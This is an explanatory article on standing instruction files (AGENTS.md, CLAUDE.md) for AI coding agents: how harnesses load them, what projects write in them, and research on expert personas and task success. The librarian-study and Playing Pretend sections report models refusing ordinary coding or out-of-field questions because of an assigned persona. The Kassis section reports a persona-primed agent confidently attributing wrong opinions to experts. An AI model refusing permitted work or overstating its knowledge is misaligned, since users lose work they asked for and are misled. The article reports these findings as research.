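# Standing instruction files for AI coding agents and their effect on production reliability

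## What an instruction file is and how a coding agent reads it

An instruction file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers write standing instructions for an AI coding agent. It sits in the project's repository (the folder that holds the code and its change history), and the agent's software loads it at the start of every session. Most of these files contain the command that runs the tests, some of the team's style preferences, and a few things the agent must never do.

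A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that lets the model read and edit files, run commands and test its work over many steps. Claude Code is the harness that the AI company Anthropic makes for its Claude models, and Codex is OpenAI's counterpart. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes the work as a loop in which the model gathers context, takes an action, verifies the result and repeats until the task is done. The model itself only produces text. When that text includes a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

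A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) uses "context" to mean the complete input to a single model call, which the harness puts together for each call. On a coding task, that input grows quickly. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the vendor's instructions on how to use tools and behave safely, followed by the developer's request, every file the model has opened and the output of every command.

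A model can draw only on its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the text in its context window. Working in a repository changes the text in the window but not the weights, and each new session starts with a fresh window. An agent that worked out yesterday that the tests need a local database will start today's session without knowing it. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025), a study of instruction files for the code editor Cursor, gives this lack of memory as a reason for writing the files.

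An instruction file changes the model's input, not its weights. The harness loads the file as text into the context window, along with everything else the model is given, and the file has an effect only while it is there. The same is true of the notes that Claude Code lets the model save for later sessions.

### A file for a small payments service

Here is an invented file for a small service that takes card payments:

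```
# AGENTS.md

- You are a senior backend engineer with long experience of payment systems.
- Run the tests with `make test`. The full suite takes about 12 minutes.
- The tests need a local PostgreSQL database. Start it with `make db`.
- HTTP handlers are in `src/api/`. Code for the card processor is in `src/gateway/`.
- Return identifiers as strings, not as numbers.
- Store amounts of money as whole cents in an integer.
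- Write log messages through `src/log.py`, not with `print`.
- Never change the production database.
```

A **role line**, such as "You are a senior backend engineer", assigns the agent an identity or a level of skill but contains no information about the repository. Real files often open with one. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) uses as its representative example a file whose first line calls the model an expert in TypeScript, Node.js, React and Tailwind.

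The lines about the test command, the database and the folders are **project facts**, which describe the repository. They can go out of date, for instance when somebody moves the handlers to another folder. An agent could find most of them by looking around. It is harder to discover that the tests take twelve minutes, and an agent that doesn't know this may mistake a slow run for a stuck one.

A **convention** chooses between implementations that would all work. A payments service could return identifiers as numbers, but this team chose strings. Ordinary tests therefore often still pass when the agent breaks a convention, although a colleague reviewing the code might notice. The lines on cents and logging are also conventions.

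The last line, on the production database, is a **prohibition**. Breaking it even once can do damage that no later edit to the code will repair.

A line's grammar often doesn't show which kind it is. "Run the tests with `make test`" is an imperative but gives the agent a fact, and "not with `print`" is a negative inside a convention. Some common lines fit more than one kind. "Run the tests before every commit" contains a fact (there are tests to run) and adds a rule of procedure, which is closest to a convention about how the team works.

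### How the text reaches the model

Suppose a developer starts an agent in `services/payments`, the payments service's folder in a larger repository, and asks it to add a refund endpoint. Before the model receives the request, the harness searches for instruction files. The two best-documented harnesses search differently.

Codex builds what OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* calls an instruction chain. It first checks the developer's personal settings folder for `AGENTS.override.md`, and uses `AGENTS.md` if that file doesn't exist. Then it checks each folder from the repository root down to the one where the developer started Codex, taking at most one file from each. It joins the files in that order, separated by blank lines, so the personal file comes first and the most local one last. By default it stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, or roughly five thousand words.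 Codex builds the chain once per run, so a developer who edits a file during a session has to restart Codex for the edit to take effect.

OpenAI's worked example also has a payments folder, where an override file replaces the general test command with `make test-payments` and forbids the agent to rotate API keys (the passwords that programs use with each other) without notifying the security channel. Codex stops its search for instruction files at the folder where it started, so if a developer launches it from the top of the repository and then asks for a change to the payments code, Codex will work without the rule about keys.

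Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four places for it, from broadest to narrowest scope: a file that an organization's IT staff install on every machine, the developer's personal file, the project's file in the repository, and `CLAUDE.local.md` for private notes on one project. Claude Code loads the instruction files in the working folder and every folder above it, starting from the top. It loads those in folders below the working folder later, when the model reads or edits something there. A session that starts at the top of the repository therefore loads the payments folder's rules once the model opens a file in that folder.

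By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it, and a `CLAUDE.local.md` counts as a CLAUDE.md for this check. Suppose a team keeps the eight lines above in AGENTS.md, and one developer adds a `CLAUDE.local.md` with private preferences. Claude Code then stops loading the team's file for that developer, including the line about the production database, unless the developer changes a setting so that it reads both.

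When two instruction files disagree, the one closest to the edited code takes precedence, according to the AGENTS.md format's website, and anything the user types in the chat overrides every file. OpenAI likewise writes that nearer files override earlier guidance because they appear later in the combined prompt. But both instructions are still in the prompt, so the outcome depends on the model following the later one. A Codex override file is an exception, because it keeps the AGENTS.md in the same directory from loading. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

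The harness then adds the text to the model's input. Claude Code sends it as a user message after the system prompt, inside a tag that marks it as a reminder from the harness, though Anthropic notes that some models receive it as a separate system message instead. For the refund task, the model receives Anthropic's system prompt, then the eight lines, then the request. Source code and test output follow as the work goes on. Anthropic calls the file "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. To block an action regardless of the model's output, a team needs permissions or hooks, which are settings and scripts that the harness applies.

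A long task can fill the window. Claude Code then compacts the session, meaning that it replaces the conversation with a summary and carries on. What happens to an instruction at this point depends on where the developer put it:

| Where the instruction is | What happens when Claude Code compacts the session |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md at the root of the project | The harness reads it again from disk and inserts the full text |
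| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | It goes into the summary with the rest; the full text returns when the model next opens a file in that subfolder |
| A rule limited to certain file paths | The same, until the model opens a matching file |
| Only in the chat | It may survive in the summary or disappear |

Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist to the root file. If "never change the production database" is only in the payments subfolder's CLAUDE.md and the developer started the session at the top of the repository, the full text returns after compaction when the model opens a payments file. A command that goes straight to the database opens no such file, so the model could issue it with only a summary of the rule in its context window, or without the rule at all.

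Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, saying that longer files take up more of the context window and make the model follow instructions less closely. Claude Code loads a root file in full up to 4 MiB. For a subfolder file, the limit is 40,000 characters if the model has a window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the file is longer, the model gets only the beginning and a note to read the rest.

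Some sessions never load the instruction file. Claude Code has a "bare" mode that skips CLAUDE.md. Anthropic recommends it for scripted runs and for the automated checks that teams run on each change, where getting the same result on every machine matters more than local configuration. Cloud sessions start from a fresh copy of the repository and don't load the personal file on the developer's laptop. Two agents can therefore work on the same code with different instructions. To check which instructions are in use, a developer can run `/context` in Claude Code, which lists the files loaded at launch, or ask Codex to summarize its current instructions.

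### From Cursor rules to AGENTS.md

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, was among the first tools to read an instruction file, which it named `.cursorrules`. Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 of these files from public GitHub repositories. The oldest dates from May 2023 and the next from April 2024, and developers began creating them in large numbers in mid-2024. In February 2025, Cursor declared the single file a legacy format and directed users to a folder of smaller rule files, each of which can apply to particular parts of the code.

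Anthropic released Claude Code, with its CLAUDE.md, in the same month. GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini tools had their own file names, so a team using three different agents might keep three versions of the same instructions. AGENTS.md was created to solve this problem. Codex adopted the name in May 2025, and Galster and colleagues date the public specification to August. OpenAI, Google, Cursor and two smaller makers of coding agents, Amp and Factory, developed the format, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after it. An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) and has no required fields.

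For more than a year, Claude Code did not adopt the shared AGENTS.md filename. In *Feature Request*, the GitHub user DylanLIiii asked Anthropic to support it because Codex, Amp and Cursor were already converging on it and CLAUDE.md seemed too tied to one product. Anthropic long stated in its documentation that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md, and suggested creating a CLAUDE.md that imports the other file. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in its changelog that Claude Code would read AGENTS.md in any project without a CLAUDE.md. Five days later, the company extended this to sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

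Projects had mostly switched away from CLAUDE.md by then. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked at which instruction file each project created first. CLAUDE.md was the first file for 73.7% of projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025, and for 17.1% of those that adopted them from May 2026 on.

### How common the files are and what they contain

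Zarzycki's study is the broadest so far of what established projects write. It covers all 22,854 public repositories that GitHub's search returned on October 16, 2026 with at least 1,000 stars (users' marks of approval), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the root. The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest tier to 59.6% among the 89 most-starred projects, and varied by language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Where both files existed, CLAUDE.md usually just pointed to AGENTS.md.

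Galster and colleagues found instruction files in 2,586 of 32,564 serious software projects in February 2026, about 8%. Their sample includes much less popular projects and excludes any that began after January 1, 2024, so the difference between 8% and 26% does not measure eight months of growth.

*The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) is the better source on growth. Sharma, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, ran the same GitHub search that the AGENTS.md website uses. On November 27, 2026, it returned 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. Roughly half were at the root of a repository, so 719,000 separate projects had one; the rest were in subfolders. There were also 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and nearly the same number of repositories used each name. These totals include many small personal projects. Among the 100 most-starred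 repositories, 52 had an instruction file, up from 47 in September. Linux was one of those that had added one. OpenAI's own Codex project deleted its root AGENTS.md at the end of September, along with its other local guidance for agents. The number of files has grown even though researchers still disagree on whether they help agents complete their tasks.

The typical set of instructions in the census is 818 words long, and the middle 80% run from 163 to 3,010 words. Zarzycki had language models split the text into 341,852 statements and classify them. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions and 17.6% are references, such as commands and pointers to other files. Descriptions and references mostly match the project facts in the payments example, while rules cover its conventions, prohibitions and procedures. Directives range from strict orders to permissions,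 and plain imperatives are the most common form. Although 77.8% of projects forbid something, prohibitions make up only 15.8% of the average project's directives.

Rules about the code's conventions and quality appear in 74.4% of projects, and rules about building and delivering the software in 72.6%. About half of all projects include an instruction to verify work before declaring it done. Three quarters of directives give no reason, and only one project in ten cites an incident or other evidence for a rule. The figures for subject matter are less reliable than the others. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand, the models agreed with him 82 to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule, but only 43 to 50% on its subject.

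Jiang and Nam found a similar pattern in Cursor's newer rule files from 401 repositories. They sorted the lines into conventions, guidelines, project information, examples and LLM directives, their term for instructions about the model's own behavior. Much of this resembles the documentation programmers have always written for each other. The LLM directives, the category closest to the role line, have no counterpart in that documentation and look more like the tricks people use when writing prompts.

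Few instruction files cover security. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and checked for sixteen types of content. In the paper's first version, 69.9% of the files covered implementation details and 67.7% the architecture, but only 14.5% specified any security requirement and the same share any performance requirement. The figures differ slightly in a revised version, where test procedures are the most common type at 75.9%, but it still concludes that developers provide few guardrails for security or performance. Sun and colleagues, who read 65 Cursor files closely, also found security less often than code quality or project structure. The payments file above would be among the majority with no security requirement, since it forbids changes to the production database but has no instructions for handling card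 numbers.

Developers usually maintain these files, at least in popular projects. In the census, 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. The figure was 32.7% for the older `.cursorrules` files, but most of those came from small repositories with a single contributor. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues wrote that the files change like configuration code, through frequent small additions, and found them hard to read.

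Agents are making a growing share of the edits to instruction files. In the census, at least 15.8% of the instruction sets contain the signature of a command that generates a first draft from the code, and 24.5% of all commits (recorded changes) to the files are marked as involving an AI tool. Sharma counted only the most-starred projects, excluding one that would have dominated the total, and found that the share of AI-written commits rose from 6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in October and November 2026. Both counts exclude undeclared AI help, so the true shares are probably higher.

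## What telling the agent it is an expert changes

The payments file opens with a role line telling the agent that it is a senior backend engineer. The developer who wrote it presumably hopes the agent will work like one, but the line doesn't require anything a reviewer could check.

Suppose the developer is worried about refunds. A card processor sometimes completes a refund but fails to send back a confirmation, and a program that simply tries again will pay the customer twice. An engineer who has worked on payments knows this. The developer could put the worry into the file in three ways:

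```
Identity:     You are a senior backend engineer with long experience
              of payment systems.

Knowledge:    The card processor sometimes completes a refund even
              though our request timed out.

Requirement:  When retrying a refund, reuse its idempotency key. Add a
              test that submits one refund twice and expects one payment.
```

An idempotency key is a unique label that lets the processor recognize a repeated request. Given only the identity, the model has to infer both that confirmations can be lost and how to handle that. The knowledge line supplies the first point but leaves the remedy open. The requirement describes what the finished code must do, so a test can show whether the agent complied, which no test can do for "You are a senior backend engineer".

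Project facts give the agent knowledge, while conventions and prohibitions set requirements. Many prompts that vendors and researchers call roles or personas combine an identity with knowledge, requirements, or both, so the evidence on role lines is harder to interpret than it looks.

### The case for role lines

The most detailed case comes from GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md*, which draws on an analysis of more than 2,500 files from public repositories. It reports that the files that work give the agent a specific job or persona, exact commands, clear boundaries and examples of good output, and that most of those that fail are too vague. It contrasts "You are a helpful coding assistant", which fails, with a successful instruction that casts the agent as a test engineer who writes tests for React components, follows the examples provided and does not change the source code.

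Without the identity, the successful line becomes "Write tests for React components, follow these examples and leave the source code alone", which asks for the same work. The successful and unsuccessful lines differ in task, examples and prohibition as well as in role, so comparing them can't show what the role contributes. GitHub also gives no measure of success for the 2,500 files. Its list of six areas that a top-tier file should cover (commands, testing, project structure, code style, git workflow and boundaries) doesn't include a persona. The advice is for Copilot's custom agents, which each have their own file and one narrow job, such as documentation, whereas a general file like the payments team's AGENTS.md applies to every kind of task.

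Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also often encourages users to assign roles such as "math teacher" or "tax expert", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal.

Early experiments with teams of agents seemed to support this. In *ChatDev* (2023), several copies of GPT-3.5 with roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester build a small program together. When the researchers removed the roles from every agent's system prompt, the share of programs that compiled and ran fell from 88% to 58%, and a combined quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22. Removing any other component did less harm. But the roles also included requirements, such as a preference for graphical interfaces, without which the programmer wrote command-line programs, and a careful review for bugs. In *MetaGPT* (2023), a similar system, adding roles beyond the engineer also produced more programs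 that ran, but each role there is an additional agent with its own step in the process, and an extra round of review might help whatever the reviewer's title is.

A defender of role lines could claim several benefits. The line may give the agent a profession's vocabulary and tone. It may set a standard of care, so that the agent checks cases it would otherwise skip. It may bring habits, such as writing short functions, that would take a page to list. The most ambitious claim is that it gives access to expertise the model has but doesn't use by default. On this view, a language model learns from text by people of every skill level, and an expert identity steers it toward the better text. If that is right, expert roles should produce more correct answers, especially when the role matches the subject.

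### Expert roles and exam questions

Most research on telling a model it is an expert uses exam questions, which have known answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They used open models from four families. No role produced significantly better results than leaving the role out, and some produced worse results. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles.

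Zheng and colleagues also found that the difference in accuracy between roles was explained little by how common the role's words were, how closely the role resembled the question or how predictable the prompt was to the model. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results would raise accuracy considerably, but their methods for picking it in advance often did no better than choosing at random. Chance alone would produce much of this pattern, since some of 162 attempts at a question are likely to be right by luck.

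Roles do have some effect of their own. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), Luz de Araujo and Roth gave seven models 162 personas and found that results varied more between personas than between 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Their follow-up with two other researchers, *Principled Personas* (2025), reports the most favorable results for expert personas. It sets a modest standard, doing at least as well as with no persona, and finds that across nine models and 27 tasks expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the persona often made results worse.

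In *Playing Pretend* (December 2025), Wharton's Generative AI Labs repeated the exercise with harder questions, giving six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 from another. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, expert personas gave no consistent gain, and it made little difference whether a physics question went to a "physics expert". Asking the models to answer like a toddler cut accuracy in four of the six. The simplest explanation is that current models already answer hard questions about as well as they can. Lennart Meincke, a co-author, said that people expected personas to help a great deal when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today".

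In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas reduced accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a one-sentence persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona pushes the model to follow instructions at the expense of recalling facts, which would explain why the longer persona reduced accuracy more. They then propose PRISM, a training method that applies a persona only where it helps.

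Hu and colleagues tested six open, mostly small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, the somewhat larger Mixtral 8x7B, and two models of seven and eight billion parameters trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They scored each model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, rather than having it write out answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the persona cut accuracy in social science from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is no better than guessing, even though the persona for those questions only described a capable and helpful assistant. That description more likely disturbed the model's choice of letter than erased its knowledge of social science. Zheng and colleagues, who also used MMLU questions, found Qwen2.5-7B insensitive to all 162 of their roles, while Hu's team found that expert personas lowered its score by almost three points. The harm to factual recall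 therefore seems to depend heavily on the experimental set-up.

### Expert roles and code

Hu and colleagues also report that personas make models worse at coding, but they did not run the code. They used the ten two-turn coding questions in MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, grade the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | No persona | Average of all 12 personas | Coding expert |
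|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.40 | 7.48 | 6.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.00 | 7.36 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.30 | 7.92 | 7.15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 5.70 | 6.13 | 6.30 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 5.10 | 6.33 | 6.55 |

The expert persona lowered the judge's score for the three ordinary models and raised it for the two reasoning models. On the reasoning models, the twelve personas, which included a storyteller and a humanities scholar, helped on average nearly as much as the coding expert, so expertise can't explain most of the gain. Hu's team think the extra text itself prompted more reasoning. The test had only ten questions, and some scores had error margins as large as a full point, so the individual differences mean little.

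The long version of the coding persona also combines an identity with instructions. It tells the model it is a senior software engineer, then asks for code that is correct first and clean second, handles edge cases and validates inputs. Even with those requirements, all three ordinary models scored lower with this persona than with none.

Khojah and colleagues (2025) tested generated code by running it. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) describes their experiment, which used 221 Python functions from GitHub projects and every combination of five prompting techniques, for a total of 7,072 prompts. One technique was a persona, which told the model to act as a software developer who follows best practices. Others gave the model information, such as the function's signature (its name and expected arguments), a list of available packages,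 or two examples of inputs and outputs. The signature and the examples had the clearest effect on correctness. Neither the persona nor the package list had a statistically significant effect, so extra information did not always help. With the persona, the code contained fewer "smells", patterns that suggest it will be hard to maintain, but was correct slightly less often.

The models solved between 31% and 90% of these tasks, depending on difficulty, which left plenty of room for a useful persona to improve the results. That makes this study the best evidence that a role line doesn't improve the correctness of single functions. Its weakness is that its main models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and a 22-billion-parameter Mistral, are old. Rudyk and colleagues replicated part of the study across model generations but left out the persona. The techniques they kept helped the newer GPT model less than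 its predecessor, and sometimes reduced its accuracy.

### The librarian study

The most careful recent experiment on personas and code is *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, July 2026). It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers, who work at Bluebear Security, wrote down their hypotheses and most of their analysis plan before collecting any data.

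The researchers compared four system prompts. One was neutral, and the other three each described a person in several paragraphs of biography, without instructions on how to write code. Maya is a senior engineer who likes structure and explicit interfaces. Ron is a startup engineer who distrusts abstraction and keeps things minimal. Linnea is a research librarian, included as a control to test whether a biography of similar length but unrelated to engineering would also change the results.

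Each model received twelve tasks under each prompt, five times over, which makes 480 completions. The tasks asked it to restructure, debug or write code in Python or TypeScript, and each came with 8 to 11 automated tests. The model answered once, with no tools and no chance to run anything. The table gives the average length of the visible answer, relative to the neutral prompt, and the share of tests passed:

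| Persona | Opus: length | Opus: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length | GPT-5.5: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.92 | – | 0.97 |
| Maya (thorough engineer) | +16% | 0.87 | −3% | 0.96 |
| Ron (minimalist engineer) | −30% | 0.90 | −25% | 0.96 |
| Linnea (librarian) | −20% | 0.67 | −9% | 0.95 |

No persona raised correctness on either model. The engineer personas changed the style of Opus's answers roughly as their biographies would suggest. As Ron, Opus gave much shorter answers, and its code varied less from run to run. The longer answers it gave as Maya were no more correct.

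The Linnea biography had the largest effect, one the researchers hadn't planned for. In 55 of 60 answers, Opus added a disclaimer in character, for instance that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code; in one, Opus offered to find three books about data structures. An answer without code scores zero, and those twelve zeros account for nearly three quarters of the fall from 0.92 to 0.67, assuming Opus would otherwise have done as well on them as usual. The 48 answers with code averaged about 0.84. Given the same biography, GPT-5.5 wrote the code without disclaimers or refusals.

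Salomon and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because they defined and counted the disclaimers only after seeing them. The 480 completions also come from just twelve tasks, and five answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When the researchers allowed for this, the personas' effect on correctness no longer differed significantly between the two models (p = 0.12), but the difference in visible length remained strong. The disclaimers appeared in a majority of Opus's answers on all twelve tasks, so a few odd tasks don't account for them.

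No persona raised correctness, but the experiment could have missed a useful improvement because the scores had little room to rise. With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 already passed 97% of the tests. With about ten tests for each of 60 answers, that left roughly 20 failures to prevent. A persona that prevented a quarter of them would be worth having, but it would raise the score by less than one percentage point, too little for this experiment to distinguish from chance. Opus had only slightly more room, about eight points. The scores had plenty of room to fall, so the study could detect a harmful persona far more easily than a helpful one. In a pilot, the researchers looked for harder tasks but could lower the baseline only by making the tasks artificially adversarial.

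The study also doesn't show that the engineer personas are harmless. The researchers decided in advance to treat a persona as equivalent to no persona if its effect on correctness was clearly smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. For Ron on Opus, the estimate was a loss of 0.17, but the plausible range, from a loss of 0.65 to a gain of 0.31, was too wide to meet that threshold.

### Which explanations fit the results

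The claim about hidden expertise fits the evidence worst. It predicts that an expert role matched to the task will work better than a mismatched one, but the match mattered little in these experiments. It also wrongly predicts gains in the study by Khojah's team, where the models had room to improve.

Assigning an identity works better for habits, at least on Opus. Linnea's biography doesn't mention code or declining to write it, so Opus inferred from "librarian" what a librarian might do when someone asks for TypeScript. A developer relies on the same kind of inference when writing "senior backend engineer" instead of a list of practices, but can't choose which habits come with the identity, such as the book recommendations that nobody at Bluebear wanted.

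Ron is weaker evidence that a character changes a model's habits, because his biography includes the sentence "The code you write is usually shorter than your teammates." The model could have shortened its code because of the character or because of that sentence. GPT-5.5 showed no sign of playing the librarian but still cut its answers by a quarter when given Ron's biography, so the sentence probably caused much of the reduction. If so, a developer who wants short code could write "Keep changes short" and leave out the biography. Salomon and colleagues did not test the sentence and the character separately.

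The best evidence that a persona can set a standard of care comes from research on safety rather than code. Hu and colleagues measured how often a model refused requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers. With no persona, the model refused 53.2% of them. Adding the single sentence "You are a safety monitor" raised the rate by 8.9 percentage points, so naming a role can be enough to make a model more cautious. A longer version, which also explained how to judge requests and when to refuse, raised it by 17.7 points. Hu's team argue that a persona amplifies behavior the model has already learned in training. It is unclear whether "senior engineer" amplifies careful coding in the same way. The persona in Khojah's experiment reduced code smells, which suggests it might, but the code also passed slightly fewer tests.

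Telling an agent it is an expert clearly changes the tone of its answers, though the effect fades as other text enters the context window. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, gave Claude personas of four well-known AI researchers and had four other models try to identify the persona from each answer. On short, open questions, they did far better than chance. When Kassis added about 7,000 characters of task material to the same questions, their success rate fell by 20 percentage points for a one-line persona. A coding agent usually reads far more than 7,000 characters in a session, so a role line at the top of the file may have little influence on tone by the time the agent edits anything.

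Kassis also summarizes a 2026 analysis by Xiao and colleagues of 1,140 open questions and 38 expert roles. Answers to prompts that assigned an expert role sounded more expert but were less clear, and the plain prompt did better on technology questions.

Some of the effects that people credit to a role may come from adding any personal description at all. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave models programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and described the user instead of the model, stating a nationality, a gender and a level of experience. Nothing in the descriptions could help with an algorithm, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer puzzles on average, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B improved by 3.4 to 5.7% under every description. If a team adds a role line and its agent's results move by a few points,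 the claimed expertise may therefore not be the cause.

### Role lines inside a coding agent

Almost all of these experiments tested single answers. No published experiment appears to have changed only the role line in a multi-step coding agent's instructions and then run tests on the resulting code. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Dhuri's test of four coding agents, used a rules file that opens with a role line, but it tested the file as a whole.

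Kassis comes closest. He ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and gave each session one of four kinds of context: no file, a persona of about 33 words naming an expert, a long profile that a model had written from memory, or a long profile that his software had compiled from the expert's published work. The tasks included code review, debugging strategy and planning a refactoring (reorganizing code without changing its behavior). Kassis planted 21 problems across four of the tasks, and the agent found 94 to 97% of them in every condition, including the one with no file. As in the librarian study, a persona could hardly have helped. The agent also gave advice in these tasks rather than writing code, so the results are weak evidence about whether a role line changes the code an agent writes.

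Another of Kassis's experiments separates identity from knowledge more cleanly. He asked the agent 20 questions about obscure opinions that the experts had published. With the profile compiled from their work, it answered all 20 correctly. Without access to that work, it got at most ten right, whatever the persona. The plain agent declined to answer when it didn't know, and never attributed a wrong opinion to an expert. With the one-line persona, it did so in one to three answers, depending on who graded them. Those numbers are small, but all four graders saw the same pattern, in which the persona made the agent more willing to answer without adding to its knowledge. Nobody has tested whether something similar happens with code. If it does, an agent told that it has long experience of payment systems might be less inclined to look up how a particular processor handles a refund.

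Results from single answers might not carry over to agents. An agent also has to decide things like whether to run the tests again and when to stop, and an identity could influence any of these choices. But test failures let the agent correct a poor first attempt, which could erase differences between roles. Hu's team and Bluebear's also put their personas in the system prompt, whereas Claude Code usually sends the instruction file after it. Hu's team found that a persona helped more and harmed less in the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, but its position made little difference on Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral.

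A role line is only a dozen words long, so a team loses little by keeping one that fits the work. A role that doesn't fit is a greater risk. According to Knowledge at Wharton, models in the *Playing Pretend* experiments sometimes refused questions outside their assigned field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. This is less likely to affect GitHub's custom agents, because a documentation agent mostly gets documentation tasks. The payments team's agent is assigned the role of senior backend engineer in every session, even when someone asks it to fix the layout of the refund page. An outright refusal seems unlikely there, since the role is still related to the task. But if the team is mainly concerned about duplicate refunds, the line about idempotency keys addresses that directly without implying that page layout is outside the agent's role.

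## Whether project information raises task success

The rest of the file may still be useful even though role lines had poor results. Project facts have a more obvious purpose, since an agent that reads `make test` at the start of a session doesn't have to work out how to run the tests.

Project information can save an agent work without making its code correct. A project fact should raise task success only if the agent needs it for the task, lacks it, and cannot find it quickly. Coding agents search repositories quickly, so the last condition excludes much of what teams write down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts a page about the architecture, which may repeat what a search would find, with one short command specific to the repository, which may spare the agent a failed exploration. Searching also cannot find knowledge that nobody has recorded. A developer interviewed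 in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described having to ask a colleague why some code looked the way it did, "but the model has no way to ask".

For the payments agent and its refund endpoint, the hypothesis makes these predictions:

| Fact | How the agent could learn it without the file | Likely effect of the line |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP handlers are in `src/api/` | List the folders | Almost none |
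| `make test` runs the tests | Open the Makefile | Saves a step or two |
| The tests need a local database | Run them and read the error | Saves a failed run |
| The full suite takes 12 minutes | Run it and wait | Saves time, perhaps more than once |
| The processor sometimes completes a refund even though the request timed out | Probably no way | Could prevent a serious bug |

Only the fact about timeouts is likely to turn a wrong change into a correct one. But an experiment would detect this benefit only if its tests simulated a refund that times out, because otherwise code that pays the customer twice would still pass.

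### Task success with and without a file

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test, reported in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They gave four agents the same tasks with no instruction file, with a model-generated file and, where one existed, with the developers' own file. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and the open model Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code.

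The researchers took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix real issues from popular Python projects and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Those projects have no instruction files, so the researchers could only compare a generated file with none. To test files written by developers, they built a second benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories. Language models wrote the task descriptions and tests. The researchers then inspected every task by hand and loosened the tests for 25 tasks because they required incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message.

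Success rates on the 138 new tasks were as follows:

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised average success by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by about 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither drop was statistically significant. Most of the gain from developers' files came from Qwen, the weakest model, while the other three models gained half a point on average. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about four points, so this only hints that weaker models benefit more.

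The paper reports a 7% advantage for developers' files over generated ones, but the averages (62.0 and 57.8) differ by only 4.2 points. The 7% figure matches these averages only as a relative increase, whereas the 2.4% and 2% figures are differences in points.

Having a stronger model write the file didn't consistently help. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen received files generated by GPT-5.2 or Sonnet 4.5, their success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on the new tasks. Neither the prompt used to generate the file nor the file's length made a consistent difference.

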